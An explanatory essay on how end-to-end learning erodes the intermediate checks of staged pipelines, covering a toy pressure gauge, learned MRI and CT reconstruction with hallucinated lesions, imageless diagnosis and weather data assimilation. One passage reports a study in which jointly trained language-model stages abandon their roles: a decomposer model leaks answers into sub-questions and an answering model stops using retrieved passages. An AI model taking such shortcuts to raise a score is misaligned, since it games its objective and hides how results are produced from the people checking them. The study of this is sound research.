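# What auditability is lost when end-to-end learning replaces staged scientific pipelines

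## What is a staged pipeline, and what can be checked between its stages?

A staged pipeline is a computation split into steps, where each step has its own task and people can judge it separately. Scientists and engineers get many of their numbers this way. A weather centre estimates the current state of the atmosphere from observations, then computes how that state will change. A hospital scanner records raw signals, software turns them into an image, and a radiologist reads the image. Each stage passes an intermediate quantity to the next. This quantity has its own meaning and usually its own unit, such as a temperature field in kelvin or the energy of a molecule, so people who did not build the pipeline can compare it with something outside the pipeline.

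Neural networks have replaced single stages of such pipelines and, in some fields, the whole path from raw data to result. The new systems are often more accurate, but many do not produce the intermediate quantities, or produce them with a changed meaning. This matters for auditability, the extent to which someone other than the builder can check why a result came out as it did and find where an error entered.

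### A gauge with two stages

Suppose an engineer wants to know the pressure in a sealed, rigid tank of gas without fitting a pressure sensor. At constant volume, the pressure is proportional to the absolute temperature, P = kT, where k depends on how much gas the tank holds. The engineer instead installs a temperature probe, a thin wire whose electrical resistance rises as it warms. Stage one converts the resistance into a temperature, which is the intermediate quantity. Stage two multiplies the temperature by k, which the operator works out by weighing the gas at each filling. If k is 2 hectopascals (hPa) per kelvin and the gas is at 300 K, the gauge shows 600 hPa.

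Stage one uses the physics of the wire to infer temperature from resistance. A forward model uses the same physics in the other direction, to calculate what an instrument would measure if the world were in a given state. If the wire has a resistance of 100 ohms at 273 K and gains 0.4 ohms per kelvin, the forward model gives 110.8 ohms at 300 K. The residual is the difference between the measured resistance and the resistance the forward model predicts from the reported temperature. Weather centres compute the same kind of difference for their observations and call it the innovation.

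Measurement science has a formal version of all this. OIML's *Guide to the expression of uncertainty in measurement* (2020), published by the International Organization of Legal Metrology, describes multi-stage measurement models, in which the outputs of one stage are the inputs of the next. One of its examples is the length of a piece of string, which it breaks into ten quantities, among them the thermal expansion of the steel tape, the bending of the tape and the fraying of the string's ends. Each has its own estimate and its own uncertainty. (The guide concedes that some of this is more than a piece of string deserves.)

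### Two errors that cancel

Suppose stage one of the gauge reads 1 K too warm. At 300 K it reports 301 K, which stage two alone would convert to 602 hPa. But before delivery, the engineer tuned the gauge against a reference pressure gauge, using a fitting routine to choose a constant for stage two to add. The fitted constant is −2, so the display shows 2 × 301 − 2 = 600 hPa, which is correct. The display is correct at every temperature because the constant always cancels the 2 hPa added by the 1 K error.

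Then someone adds 50% more gas to the tank, and the operator correctly sets k to 3. The true pressure at 300 K is now 900 hPa, but the gauge shows 3 × 301 − 2 = 901 hPa. The final error has risen from zero to +1 hPa, although nothing in the gauge broke.

These are compensating errors. No number of readings of the displayed pressure at the first filling could have revealed them, but a single reading from an ordinary thermometer in the tank would have, because it would have shown 300 K instead of 301 K even while the displayed pressure looked perfect.

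In a less artificial case, Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *HydroTuring*, fitted two simple models of a river catchment to the same synthetic record of daily runoff. One model conserves water, while the other sends 15% of its water input into a sink that is missing from its outputs. On the standard score for such models, where 1 is a perfect fit, the model that conserves water reached 0.97 and the leaking one 0.93. A widely cited guideline rates anything above 0.75 as very good.

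### What people can check between the stages

Comparing the pipeline's intermediate temperature with a thermometer reading is the strongest check available here, because the reading relies on none of the pipeline's assumptions. This check is possible only because the quantity passed between the stages is a temperature, which other instruments can measure.

Checking residuals requires no second instrument, but it detects fewer kinds of error. If the 1 K fault is in the software that converts resistance to temperature, the residual exposes it, because the forward model predicts 111.2 ohms at the reported 301 K and the measured resistance is 110.8 ohms. If instead the wire has aged and its resistance has risen by 0.4 ohms, the measured resistance is 111.2 ohms and the software reports 301 K. The forward model then predicts 111.2 ohms, so the residual is zero. The residual tests the calculation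 against the assumed physics of the wire, which is wrong in the second case. Many instruments also have a null space, meaning changes in the unknown that leave every measurement the same. Residuals cannot show errors of that kind even when the assumed physics is correct.

Conservation laws allow a third check, because a sealed tank cannot lose gas. The faulty gauge reports 600 hPa and 301 K. Dividing the pressure by the temperature gives a k of about 1.993, which implies 0.3% less gas than the operator weighed in. Someone with both readings and the weighing slip could catch the fault without visiting the tank, but they could not do this check if the temperature were missing.

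Li and colleagues built a suite of 37 tests on this principle to check whether a river model conserves mass, energy and momentum. In the basic test, rain over ten years minus evaporation, runoff and the change in every store must differ from zero by no more than 5% of the total rain. The leaking model fails in all 20 runs. The suite also includes a deliberately broken model that passes this test by setting its stored water to whatever value makes the sum balance. Only a second criterion, that each store stay within its physical range, catches it. The same criterion caught an established, hand-written model that reported 363 mm of water in a soil profile with room for 320 mm.

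Fault localisation means finding which stage caused a wrong result. In the gauge, this takes two subtractions. Stage one outputs 301 K when the thermometer shows 300 K, so its error is +1 K. Given the true 300 K, stage two outputs 598 hPa instead of 600 hPa, so its error is −2 hPa. *End-to-End Learning vs. Modular Architectures* (2026), which compares self-driving systems, says that developers of a modular system can trace an error to perception or planning and repair it there, while developers of a system trained as one piece will probably have to debug the whole system.

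An engineer can also swap one stage for another, since any probe that reports kelvin will fit. Putting a perfect probe in the faulty gauge makes the display worse, moving it from 600 hPa to 598, because the constant in stage two now corrects an error that is gone. This change is useful because it reveals that stage two had been compensating for an error in stage one.

Wu, Guo and colleagues (2021), in *Fixes That Fail*, studied this effect in systems built from several learned models. They count an improvement as self-defeating only if the later stage gets worse even after retraining on the improved input. The gauge doesn't meet this definition, because refitting the constant would fix it. They trace the harm to three sources. The improved output may lack something that even the best possible later stage would need. The later stage may be too simple to use the better input. In one illustration,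 the first model places points more accurately, but the second model can only draw straight lines, and no straight line separates the accurate points into the right classes. Or the later stage may have too few training examples to find the new solution. They also produced the effect in a realistic system that detects cars and pedestrians in stereo images. They argue that learned models lack an explicit specification of what they do, so engineers cannot swap them as they would ordinary software modules.

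Finally, anyone can calculate how uncertainty in one stage affects the next. If the temperature is uncertain by 0.1 K, the pressure is uncertain by 0.2 hPa at the first filling and by 0.3 hPa after the refill. Merging two stages need not prevent this check, as an OIML example from spectroscopy shows. The example finds the area under a peak in a noisy signal y. Stage one smooths the signal, z = Cy, and stage two takes a weighted sum, p = wᵀz. If U is the table of variances and covariances of the signal, the table for the smoothed values is CUCᵀ, and the variance of the peak area is wᵀCUCᵀw. Writing the calculation as the single step p = wᵀCy gives the same variance, and the analyst doesn't have to work out the table for the smoothed values. Merging therefore loses nothing as long as C and w are written down. The guide favours merging where possible, and treats separate stages as necessary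 when one laboratory determines a calibration and another uses it.

### One error for the whole path

End-to-end training adjusts all the steps from raw input to final output together to reduce a single measure of error in the final output. Glasmachers (2017) defines it in *Limits of End-to-End Learning* as gradient-based learning applied to the system as a whole, which requires every module to be differentiable. The procedure runs an input through all the steps and compares the final output with the right answer. It then works backwards through the steps, using the chain rule of calculus to compute how the error would change if each adjustable number changed a little. It adjusts every number slightly in the direction that lowers the error, and repeats.

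Suppose the gauge's first stage has a temperature error of a kelvin and its second stage adds a constant b, in hPa. At the first filling, the final error is e = 2a + b. Training lowers e², whose slope is 4e with respect to a and 2e with respect to b. Both slopes are zero when e is zero, whatever a is. Every pair with b = −2a is therefore a perfect solution by e², the only measure used in training, including (a, b) = (0, 0), (1, −2) and (−5, 10).

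Suppose the thermometer stage starts out correct and only stage two is wrong, with a = 0 and b = 2. If both numbers have the same learning rate, gradient descent moves a twice as fast as b and stops at a = −0.8 and b = 1.6. The display is now right, but the thermometer, which was correct before training, reads 0.8 K too cold. Training used only the error in the display, so nothing kept the thermometer reading accurate.

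More varied training data would have prevented this. Data from both fillings impose 2a + b = 0 and 3a + b = 0 together, and only a = b = 0 satisfies both. But the gauge has only two adjustable numbers. In a network with millions, errors can cancel in far more ways, and its builders will rarely know which conditions would determine a particular inner value. Glasmachers makes the general point that "nothing enforces that a specific module actually learns" its intended role. Checking whether it has done so is also hard, because complex networks are difficult to interpret.

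People have good reasons to accept this, starting with accuracy. *Revisiting Locally Supervised Learning* (2021) reports that image networks cut into separately trained modules did worse than the same networks trained end to end, and that the first few modules discarded information about the right answer. Hand-chosen stages can also make the task needlessly hard. *A Survey of End-to-End Driving* (2020) gives the example of a perception module that has to draw accurate boxes around every object in the scene, with equal weight on each, whether or not it matters to the driving. End-to-end learning can also remove preprocessing and leave less to design by hand. In *End-to-End Learning of Motion Representation for Video Understanding*, Fan, Huang and colleagues (2018) built the computation of motion features into the network, so they didn't have to compute the features beforehand and store them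 on disk. But these gains aren't automatic. When Glasmachers chained small identical modules and trained them together, each added module multiplied the training effort by roughly ten.

### How much of the pipeline survives

The mildest change is to replace one stage with a learned model and keep the quantities before and after it the same. In the gauge, a network trained on pairs of resistances and known temperatures could replace stage one. It would still output a temperature in kelvin, and every check above would still work.

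Replacing a stage with a learned model does raise a new problem, because models that do equally well on the usual tests can still give systematically different readings. Žliobaitė (2026), in *What Do Learned Models Measure?*, trained two simple linear models to infer air temperature from readings at an air-quality station, each using a partly different set of sensors. On later data, the two had comparable errors, calibration and response to added noise, but the gap between their readings varied with the true temperature. They lacked what Žliobaitė calls measurement stability, which requires that models the same learning procedure could equally well have produced agree on the quantity they measure. Žliobaitė concludes that where models disagree like this, the measurement is not well defined and neither model can be considered the valid one. That seems too strong for this case. The replaced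 stage still outputs degrees, so anyone can compare each model's output with the real temperatures in the data set and see where it goes wrong.

A jointly trained pipeline still produces the intermediate quantity, but training adjusts it to improve the final output, as with the gauge whose thermometer drifted to −0.8 K. *Video Enhancement with Task-Oriented Flow* (2017) reports the same drift in a real system. One stage estimates motion between video frames, and a later stage uses those estimates to clean up or sharpen the picture. After joint training, the motion estimates were much less accurate than those of a fixed motion network on a benchmark with known motion, but the finished video was better.

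*Do Modules Stay in Their Lane?* (Cao, Srinivasan and Bakker, 2026) found that training can cause modules to depart from their assigned roles in pipelines of language models, which pass text between stages. In one pipeline, a larger model splits a question into sub-questions and a much smaller model answers them. Training on the final answer alone raised accuracy, but it also raised the share of sub-questions that already contained the answer from 14% to 60%, so the small model only had to copy it. Adding a penalty that held the first model to its role removed 86% of the accuracy gain. In the other pipeline, a model is supposed to answer yes or no from a retrieved passage. The researchers swapped in a passage that implied the opposite answer and checked whether the model's answer changed to match. It did so 86% of the time before training and 54% afterwards, barely above the 50.6% that a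 model ignoring the passage would score.

When stages are trained jointly, people can still run the checks between them, but the results are harder to interpret. For example, a video system whose motion field fails an accuracy test may perform better than one whose motion field passes.

When a stage is removed, its output is no longer there to compare. One network goes straight from the resistance of the wire to the pressure, with only its latent state in between, a set of internal numbers to which nobody has assigned a physical meaning. Li and colleagues ran a publicly released flood-forecasting network of this kind through their suite. They could reach no verdict on 26 of the 37 tests, in 24 cases because the test needs evaporation, stored water or heat flows and the network reports only river flow. They don't count this as failure, because the network may or may not conserve water and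 its outputs can't show which. *Position* (Zhan, Yu and Jia, 2026) describes the same problem in large scientific models trained on raw measurements, where the step from measurement to usable data disappears into the training data and the parameters and is harder to audit.

Hand-written models often don't report their internal quantities either. Across the 32 models that Li and colleagues evaluated, mostly hand-written, 49% of the model-test pairs went unscored, mainly because the model did not report what the test needed. Some of these gaps are easy to fix, since a programmer can make a model output the soil moisture it already computes. That fix doesn't work for the flood network, which has no variable for soil moisture.

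### Inference inside the instrument

Žliobaitė (2026), in *AI in Science*, gives these cases a philosophical reading. On the classical view, an instrument carries out a fixed mapping, justified by physics and secured by calibration, and scientists then draw inferences from the values. In a learned instrument, the training data, the measure of error and the choice of model become part of the measuring procedure, so part of the inference happens inside the instrument, before anyone sees a value. The constant of −2 in the gauge is a small example. It amounts to the conclusion that "readings run 2 hPa too high", which was true at the filling where the routine drew it, and nobody can tell from the display that the constant is there.

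Žliobaitė argues that the usual safeguards are weaker for learned instruments. Calibration shows only how the instrument behaves on data like the calibration data. A replication may fail because two nominally identical instruments were trained on different data, and not because of anything in the experiment. Error propagation requires knowing where the uncertainty comes from, but a learned instrument often gives a single confidence score. This contrast with classical instruments may be too sharp, since, as Zhan and colleagues insist, the choices built into an ordinary staged pipeline are inferences too. Still, someone who wants to dispute a hand-chosen filter can usually find out what it is.

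Staged pipelines differ from end-to-end networks in having places where someone can stop and test a value without having followed the computation that led to it. Both can be epistemically opaque, a term the philosopher Paul Humphreys introduced for computer simulations. *The philosophical novelty of computer simulation methods* (Humphreys, 2008) calls a process epistemically opaque to a person at a given time if the person does not then know all of its epistemically relevant elements. It is essentially opaque if, given the kind of being the person is, they could not know them all. Humphreys had hand-written programs in mind, since most simulations run too fast and do too much for any human to follow. By this definition, a conventional weather model is opaque even though people wrote every equation in it.

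Philosophers disagree about whether anyone needs to be able to check between stages. In *Understanding (and) Machine Learning's Black Box Explanation Problems*, Boge reports Durán and Formanek's view that extensive testing and robustness analysis may justify trust in a model's outputs even if no one can see how it works. He contrasts this with the views of Duede, who argues that people may need to know whether a model obeys certain principles before they can estimate its reliability, and Scorzato, who argues that reliability is harder to assess when a model is harder to interpret. The gauge example partly supports both sides. Testing the display would have exposed the fault only if the tests covered more than one filling, so output tests suffice for a tester who already knows that the filling matters.

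Tests of the flood network show what such testing can and cannot find. The network passed five of the 11 tests that need only river flow and failed six. In one of the failures, Li and colleagues scaled a storm up in steps to ten times the largest in the record, adding 526 mm of rain. The network predicted that only 35 mm of the added rain would become runoff, even though the catchment's soil can hold no more than 320 mm. They ran the released weights with stand-in values for some inputs, so the result applies to that set-up and not to the operational system's forecasts. It is still a clear physical error, and they found it from the network's inputs and outputs alone. They could not trace it to the soil or to evaporation, because the network outputs neither soil moisture nor evaporation.

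## What can no longer be checked when a network makes the medical image, or skips it?

Magnetic resonance imaging (MRI) is a staged pipeline whose main intermediate result is an image. The scanner holds the body in a strong magnetic field, sends in radio pulses and records the signal that comes back, mostly from hydrogen. Additional magnetic fields make the signal's phase vary with position, so each measurement records how much of one stripe pattern is present across the body. Together, these measurements are called k-space. Software turns them into an image with an inverse Fourier transform, which adds the stripe patterns together at their measured strengths. *A Tutorial on MRI Reconstruction* (Çukur, Dar and colleagues, 2025) writes this as m(r) = ∫ M(k) e^(i2πk·r) dk, where M(k) is the measurement for stripe pattern k and m(r) is the signal from point r. A radiologist then reads the image.

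A computed tomography (CT) scanner sends X-rays through the body from many angles and measures how much of the beam the body absorbs along each line. These measurements form the sinogram, in which a single point in the body traces a sine-shaped curve as the angle changes. A standard calculation, filtered back-projection, converts the sinogram into an image in Hounsfield units, a scale on which water is 0.

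Each conventional step produces its own kind of artefact when it goes wrong. MRI is slow, so scanners often skip lines of k-space, and this causes aliasing, in which copies of the body overlap. The copies lie 1/Δk apart, where Δk is the gap between neighbouring lines. If the copies are 24 cm apart, a head that measures 20 cm from front to back does not overlap with its copies. Skipping every second line doubles the gap and brings the copies to 12 cm apart, so the tip of the nose appears near the middle of the brain, which no radiologist would mistake for disease. Leaving out the finest stripes causes ripples beside sharp edges, and a CT scan taken from too narrow a range of angles has straight lines across it. The older methods for filling in skipped measurements also leave characteristic artefacts. In a comparison by Çukur and colleagues, parallel imaging, which combines the signals of several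 receiver coils, left noise and some aliasing. Adding compressed sensing, which favours images that a few simple patterns can describe, reduced the noise but left blocky patches.

Radiologists learn to recognise these marks because they follow from the physics of the scanner, look much the same in every patient and rarely resemble anatomy. They can also act on what they see. Granstedt, Kc and colleagues (2025), in *Hallucinations in medical devices*, give the example of a radiologist who thinks smoothing has blurred a lesion and switches it off. A second radiologist can also look at the same image and locate a fault by eye, judging whether the first misread the image or the image itself was bad.

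### A network in place of the Fourier transform

AUTOMAP, an early network for MRI reconstruction, replaced the inverse Fourier transform with a learned calculation. Heckel, Jacob and colleagues (2024), in *Deep Learning for Accelerated and Robust MRI Reconstruction*, explain that its design doesn't specify how the scanner encodes the image, so the network has to learn the whole step from examples. Other networks commonly keep the Fourier transform and learn to clean up its output. Either way, the network replaces a stage, because k-space data still goes in and an image still comes out.

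The usual reason for the replacement is speed, since a network can produce a clean image from a fraction of the k-space lines. But many images fit the same incomplete measurements, and which one the network produces depends on its training images.

Antun, Renna and colleagues (2019), in *On instabilities of deep learning in image reconstruction*, tested four networks for MRI, including AUTOMAP, and two for CT. They also ran an established compressed-sensing method on the same data, to make sure that any failure came from the network and not from a problem no method could solve.

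Their first test looks for tiny changes to the image that badly damage the network's output. If x is the image, A the forward model, y = Ax the measurements and f the network, an algorithm searches for a small change r to the image that makes ‖f(y + Ar) − f(y)‖ as large as possible. For a network called Deep MRI, the worst change distorted the output so badly that a clinician would have rejected it. A smaller, invisible change was more troubling because it produced a wrong image that looked believable. For AUTOMAP, the researchers added a small heart shape to a brain image, and as the disturbance grew, the heart faded from the output and then disappeared. The rest of the image looked as if it had ordinary scanner noise, so a reader would have had little reason to suspect a missing detail.

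In the second test, they added playing-card symbols and the words "CAN U SEE IT" to the images as stand-ins for small tumours. One CT network, trained only on pictures of ellipses, lost all of these added details. Deep MRI reproduced them well, although its training images contained nothing similar. Networks that were very stable in one of the two tests tended to be very unstable in the other.

The third test gave the networks more measurements than they had in training. Conventional methods improve with more data, but three of the networks got worse, one stopped improving and only Deep MRI got better. (AUTOMAP accepts only a fixed number of measurements.)

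Haller et al. (2025), in *The current status of AI-accelerated MRI techniques in clinical use*, reply that noise tailored to a particular network is extremely unlikely in a real scanner, and that other studies found learned reconstruction fairly robust. This answers the first test well but not the other two, because a small tumour is not tailored noise and some scanners let the operator change the amount of sampling for every scan. Antun and colleagues acknowledge that large statistical studies might show such failures to be rare.

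These tests were possible because the stage was only replaced. Other methods can use the same k-space, and anyone can compare the resulting images.

The fastMRI challenge of 2020 made that comparison on real scanner data. Teams received incomplete k-space data and tried to match the image computed from the full data. According to Heckel and colleagues, the top methods were all networks trained end to end. In *On Hallucinations in Inverse Problems*, Iagaru, Gottschling and colleagues (2026) note that even some of the highest-ranked entries contained hallucinations, which are plausible but false features. They add that such details are often too small to show up in the usual image-quality scores.

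In an image of 320 by 320 pixels, with brightness running from 0 to 1, a false lesion of 5 by 5 pixels that is 0.5 too bright gives a root mean squared error, a common score, of √(25 × 0.25 / 102,400), or about 0.008. Faint grain of 0.01 across the whole image gives 0.01, which is worse. A network trained to lower this score would lower it more by removing the grain than by removing the lesion.

Scores can also miss the opposite error. In *Adaptive Sampling of k-space in Magnetic Resonance for Rapid Pathology Prediction*, Yen, Singhal and colleagues (2024) describe an imaging challenge run by NYU Langone, a New York hospital group, in which reconstructions from 12.5% of k-space began to miss disease. They attribute this to scores that reward similarity between image patches regardless of their diagnostic value.

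### Good ratings and new artefacts

Learned reconstruction is spreading quickly through hospitals, typically to make scans two to four times faster. Haller et al. asked the vendors of certified tools for their published studies and received 93, covering about 12,000 patients. In 94% of the studies, readers judged image quality by eye, but only 29% clearly examined small lesions. Because the vendors supplied the list, favourable results may be overrepresented.

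Most of the more recent studies found that images from learned reconstruction look better. *Deep Learning HASTE for Upper Abdominal MRI* reports on 166 patients who each had a conventional scan and a fast scan with learned reconstruction. Three readers rated the fast scans higher for quality and found fewer artefacts in them. *Deep Learning-Based Image Quality Enhancement Combining Denoising and Super-Resolution* compared learned and conventional reconstruction of the same raw breast MRI data, so any difference had to come from the reconstruction. The learned images had less noise, and structures stood out more clearly.

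It is less clear whether readers also find more disease. *Super-resolution deep learning reconstruction improves brain MRI quality and detection of metastases* (Asari, Yasaka and colleagues, 2025) found a gain in 47 patients, but it compared a newer learned method with an older learned one. In *Quantification of edge-enhancing effects using accelerated deep learning reconstructed orbital MRI sequences*, a study of eye socket scans, both raters found the learned images sharper overall, but their confidence in detecting disease did not change. One rater also scored the learned images lower for detail inside tissues in three of the four comparisons.

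In the *American Journal of Neuroradiology*, Hakim and colleagues evaluated Deep Resolve Boost, a commercial reconstruction tool from Siemens Healthineers, on brain and spine MRI. In the results that Iagaru and colleagues quote, image quality was good or fair in 94.5% of cases, and equal to or better than the standard scan in 95.7% of sequences (a sequence is one series of images within an examination). But 84.8% of the accelerated sequences contained new artefacts, often in the brainstem and deep grey matter, and existing artefacts were more pronounced in 27.3%.

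If the two percentages describe the same set of sequences, at least 80.5% of the sequences had new artefacts and no loss of overall quality (84.8 + 95.7 − 100 = 80.5). Removing noise raises the quality rating because raters judge the whole image and noise affects all of it. A false bright patch only a few millimetres wide still adds one to the artefact count. In two patients, images with less noise than the standard scan showed new bright patches in the temporal lobes that could be mistaken for disease.

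Zeller, writing for the manufacturer Siemens Healthineers in *Helpful Hints for Using Deep Learning Image Reconstruction*, says that its reconstruction tool tends to smooth regions that would be very noisy in a conventional image, and that this can mislead staff trained on conventional images. Readers could use noise to see where the scanner had measured poorly, but in a smoothed region, weak and strong data can look equally clean.

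Iagaru and colleagues cite the study as evidence that hallucinations in MRI are not rare. The 84.8% figure does not fully support that claim, because it does not separate obvious, harmless artefacts from false lesions. The two temporal-lobe cases are better evidence, because other sequences from the same examinations, including high-resolution 3D images, showed no lesion in either place. This check worked because the examinations included other measurements of the same tissue. If the same network had reconstructed every sequence, agreement between them would have been weaker evidence.

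### Errors that look like anatomy

Granstedt and colleagues at the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) define a hallucination as an error plausible enough that the person or program using the output would accept it. They call it impactful if it harms the task and benign if it doesn't. Other errors are obvious and traceable to a known fault of the device. Whether an error counts as a hallucination depends on the user, since a patient may believe something that a doctor would reject at once.

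Their CT example shows one error of each kind. The first image, made from a limited range of angles, has obvious streaks that an engineer can trace to the missing angles. A network produced the second image by sharpening a scan that had a quarter of the original sampling. This image looks fine, but it shows two loops of bowel and some plaque-like spots that the patient doesn't have. Only comparison with a reference image, computed conventionally from the full data, revealed them.

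The FDA scientists argue from this that a device with fewer harmful errors could still lead to worse outcomes. Medical safeguards, including clinicians' intuition, developed around errors that people can recognise. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a conventional scanner produces ten harmful errors per thousand scans and radiologists catch nine, while a learned one produces four and radiologists catch one. Three errors from the learned scanner would then reach patients, compared with one from the conventional scanner.

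The argument is sound, but it shows only what could happen. Granstedt et al. illustrate it with a mock diagram and don't report what share of each kind of error readers catch. Haller et al. expect that share to be high, because a false lesion may have a shape that no real lesion has, or appear in only one slice or one type of image, and radiologists already treat such findings with suspicion. Haller et al. also think hallucinations are probably very rare when scans are sped up two- to fourfold, as is common, but they say the problem is poorly investigated and that a study needs to be designed to test it.

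Checks of this kind work better on a feature that appears in the image than on one that is missing from it. Haller et al. describe a patient whose first, conventional brain scan showed several tiny probable metastases. They seemed to have vanished on a follow-up scan made with a commercial accelerated method, but a later conventional scan showed them again. Alone, the accelerated scan would have looked like unremarkable healthy tissue, and a doctor who had only the first two scans might have concluded that treatment was working.

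That comparison is getting harder to make. When a hospital adopts an accelerated sequence, it usually stops running the slower one, so the radiologist has no conventional version of the same scan. With tools that work on finished images, the radiologist can at least see the image that went into the network. Tools built into the scanner often give the user no access to the input data, and the user may not even be able to tell that the scanner is applying one.

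Comparisons across years also become less reliable. Programs that measure brain volume were approved on conventional images. In one study of multiple sclerosis patients that Haller et al. cite, accelerated scans gave a brain volume 0.9% lower on average than standard scans, and a thalamus (a structure deep in the brain) 4% larger. Healthy people lose about 1% of brain volume a year, so a change of reconstruction software between two visits could look like almost a year of shrinkage.

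Regulation does little to replace the lost comparison. According to Haller et al., the FDA places most accelerated sequences in class II, the middle of three risk classes, and Europe places them in class IIa, the second lowest of four. They infer that the radiologist might be held responsible for evaluating the tool, although nobody has said how to do this without the conventional scan. The American College of Radiology's accreditation programme sets image quality requirements for outpatient MRI in the United States, but many countries have no clear rules on how good an image must be for a given purpose or how many artefacts are acceptable.

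### Diagnosis without an image

Some researchers skip the image entirely. In *Machine Friendly Machine Learning*, Lee, Huang and colleagues (2018) built SinoNet, a network that detects bleeding inside the skull directly from the CT sinogram. They compared it with a standard network that worked on reconstructed images. Their measure was the AUC, the probability that a network scores a slice with bleeding higher than a slice without. With 360 viewing angles and the contrast set as a radiologist would set it, the image network reached 0.972 and SinoNet 0.951. With only 40 angles, which would need about a ninth of the radiation, SinoNet did better, at 0.942 to the image network's 0.909.

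But the researchers had no raw data from scanners. They computed the sinograms from finished CT images and made the contrast adjustment on those images too. So every sinogram in the study depended on the image reconstruction that SinoNet is supposed to make unnecessary.

Yen and colleagues developed ASMR, which chooses what to measure next during an MRI scan. A learned policy picks each new column of k-space based on the columns collected so far, and training rewards it when the correct diagnosis becomes more probable. After a fixed number of columns, a classifier predicts whether each disease on a set list is present. On six of eight tasks, in the knee, brain and prostate, ASMR came within 2% of a classifier that used images from all of k-space, using only 8% of the data.

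The network does contain an inverse Fourier step that produces an image-like array for its later layers. An auditor could display this array, but it need not show recognisable anatomy, because it comes from very incomplete data and from filters trained to classify. In the experiment, the researchers started from complete scans and hid most of the data from the policy, so they could always go back to the full image. A scanner that used ASMR in a clinic would never record the other 92%.

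The most radical proposal drops k-space as well. González-Cebrián, García-Cristóbal and colleagues (2025), in *An imageless magnetic resonance framework for fast and cost-effective decision-making*, propose answering closed medical questions directly from the raw signal over time, with scans of about three seconds. They simulated multiple sclerosis lesions in 17 digital brains and tested their networks on slices from two of them. The abstract reports an AUC close to 0.95 for detecting lesions and an R² close to 0.99 for estimating their volume (1 is a perfect fit), but these results come from different types of scan. The scan with a little spatial information achieved the higher AUC but an R² of only 0.79, while the scan with none achieved the higher R² but an AUC of only 0.80. When the researchers let the magnetic properties of tissue vary between slices, as they do between real people,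 the scan without spatial information fell to about 0.71 on both measures. They call the work an early demonstration, far from ready for use.

The scan without spatial information also raised false alarms in 16% of healthy slices. The researchers found that many of these slices were large. More tissue gives a stronger signal, so a large healthy slice can resemble a smaller one with a small lesion. They could work this out because they had built the brains and knew what each slice contained, but in a clinic such a false alarm would look like any other positive result.

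With an image, a second reader could re-examine the evidence and disagree with the first. ASMR leaves only a few columns of k-space, which no person can read. Someone could compute an image from them, but reconstructions began to miss disease when they used 12.5% of k-space, and ASMR collects less than that. A second network could produce another prediction, but if it was trained on the same labelled scans, it might well make the same mistakes.

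Comparing scans over time requires knowing where each lesion is. The vanished metastases were suspicious because the same spots were visible on the scans before and after. Yes-or-no answers would have shown only that the patient went from positive to negative and back to positive. An estimate of total lesion volume is more useful for follow-up, but it can hide changes that cancel out. If one lesion shrinks by 0.5 mL while a new one grows to 0.5 mL, the total stays the same.

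The most obvious loss is incidental findings. A radiologist who looks for bleeding on a head CT may notice a tumour that nobody asked about. SinoNet was trained to report only whether there is bleeding, and ASMR covers only the diseases on its list. Adding diseases to the list helps only with those someone thought of beforehand.

The proponents mostly accept these limits, and their case rests on the benefit to people who would otherwise get no scan. An MRI scan can take up to 40 minutes, which Yen and colleagues see as a major obstacle to screening whole populations. González-Cebrián and colleagues point out that much of a scanner's cost, including that of its very uniform magnet, comes from making pictures that humans can read. They suggest that a handheld device for less than €3,000 could estimate the excess fluid in hydrocephalus. In *Active Sampling for MRI-based Sequential Decision Making*,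 Du, Liu and colleagues (2025) describe a system that looks for a knee problem, such as a ligament sprain or cartilage loss, and then grades its severity. They have devices for accident sites and outpatient care in mind, which they say are not meant to replace general MRI. Lee and colleagues propose SinoNet as a first screen, with a full-dose CT afterwards to confirm the result.

This argument is reasonable, since medicine already relies on blood tests that give a number and no picture, and judges them by how often they are right. A confirming scan would also provide an image, but in a screening programme normally only patients with a positive result would get one, so the scan would catch false alarms but not missed disease. In the multiple sclerosis simulation, the better detector missed 8% of the slices with lesions. The missed lesions were small, at most about 0.06 mL, but a patient sent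 home on such a result would have no image to re-examine.

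## What do forecasters lose when a model goes straight from observations to forecast?

A conventional weather forecast begins with observations from satellites, weather stations, balloons, aircraft and ships. A forecast model needs the temperature, wind, humidity and pressure at every point of a global grid, but most grid points have no instrument nearby. Data assimilation fills the gaps by taking the previous forecast for the present moment, called the background, and adjusting it towards the new observations. The result, called the analysis, is the best available estimate of the current state of the atmosphere. A physical model then steps the analysis forward in time using the equations of fluid motion and thermodynamics. Finally, post-processing turns the global forecast into local ones, for example by correcting the forecast for a station that is usually colder than its surroundings.

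The analysis is the main intermediate quantity of this pipeline. At the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF), its grid points are about 9 km apart on 137 vertical levels, and each 12-hour cycle takes in more than 20 million observations, as Alexe, Boucher and colleagues (2024) report in *GraphDOP*. Every value has a unit, a place and a time, so anyone can check it against a weather balloon measurement.

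Many instruments don't measure the quantities in the analysis. An infrared sounder on a satellite, for example, measures radiation leaving the top of the atmosphere, which depends on temperature and several other things. The centre therefore uses a forward model to calculate the reading expected from the background, then subtracts this from the actual reading to get the innovation. The analysis is x_a = x_b + K(y − Hx_b), where x_b is the background, y the observations, H the forward model and y − Hx_b the innovation. K is a table of weights that depend on how much the centre trusts each observation and the background.

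### What centres do with the innovations

Forecasting centres monitor innovations to find failing instruments and faults in the forecast model, as Laloyaux, Alexe and colleagues (2025) explain in *Using Data Assimilation Tools to Dissect GraphDOP*. Suppose one satellite's readings rise to 0.5 K above the computed values over a month, while the innovations of balloons and other satellites in the same region stay the same. The satellite is then probably at fault. If the innovations of all the instruments over the region shift together, the model is more likely to be at fault. This reasoning works because the centre compares every instrument with the same estimate of the atmosphere.

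Centres also measure how much an instrument helps by repeating months of assimilation and forecasting without its data and checking how much worse the forecasts become. These observing system experiments are direct but take a lot of computing, since every question needs its own long run.

Forecast sensitivity-based observation impact (FSOI) is a cheaper method that estimates the contribution of every single observation. It starts from the error of the forecast that begins at state x:

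e(x) = (M(x) − x_ref)ᵀ C (M(x) − x_ref)

M(x) is the forecast, x_ref is the reference state for the time of the forecast, and C sets how much each variable and region counts. The error e is therefore a weighted sum of squares. The observations moved the starting state from x_b to x_a, and the resulting change in error is approximately

e(x_a) − e(x_b) ≈ (x_a − x_b)ᵀ [M_bᵀ C (M(x_b) − x_ref) + M_aᵀ C (M(x_a) − x_ref)]

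The change in forecast error equals the observations' correction to the starting state multiplied by the error's sensitivity to that state. M_bᵀ and M_aᵀ are versions of the adjoint model, which works backwards from the forecast error to the starting state. Because the correction x_a − x_b equals K(y − Hx_b), this change splits into one share per observation. A negative share means the observation improved the forecast.

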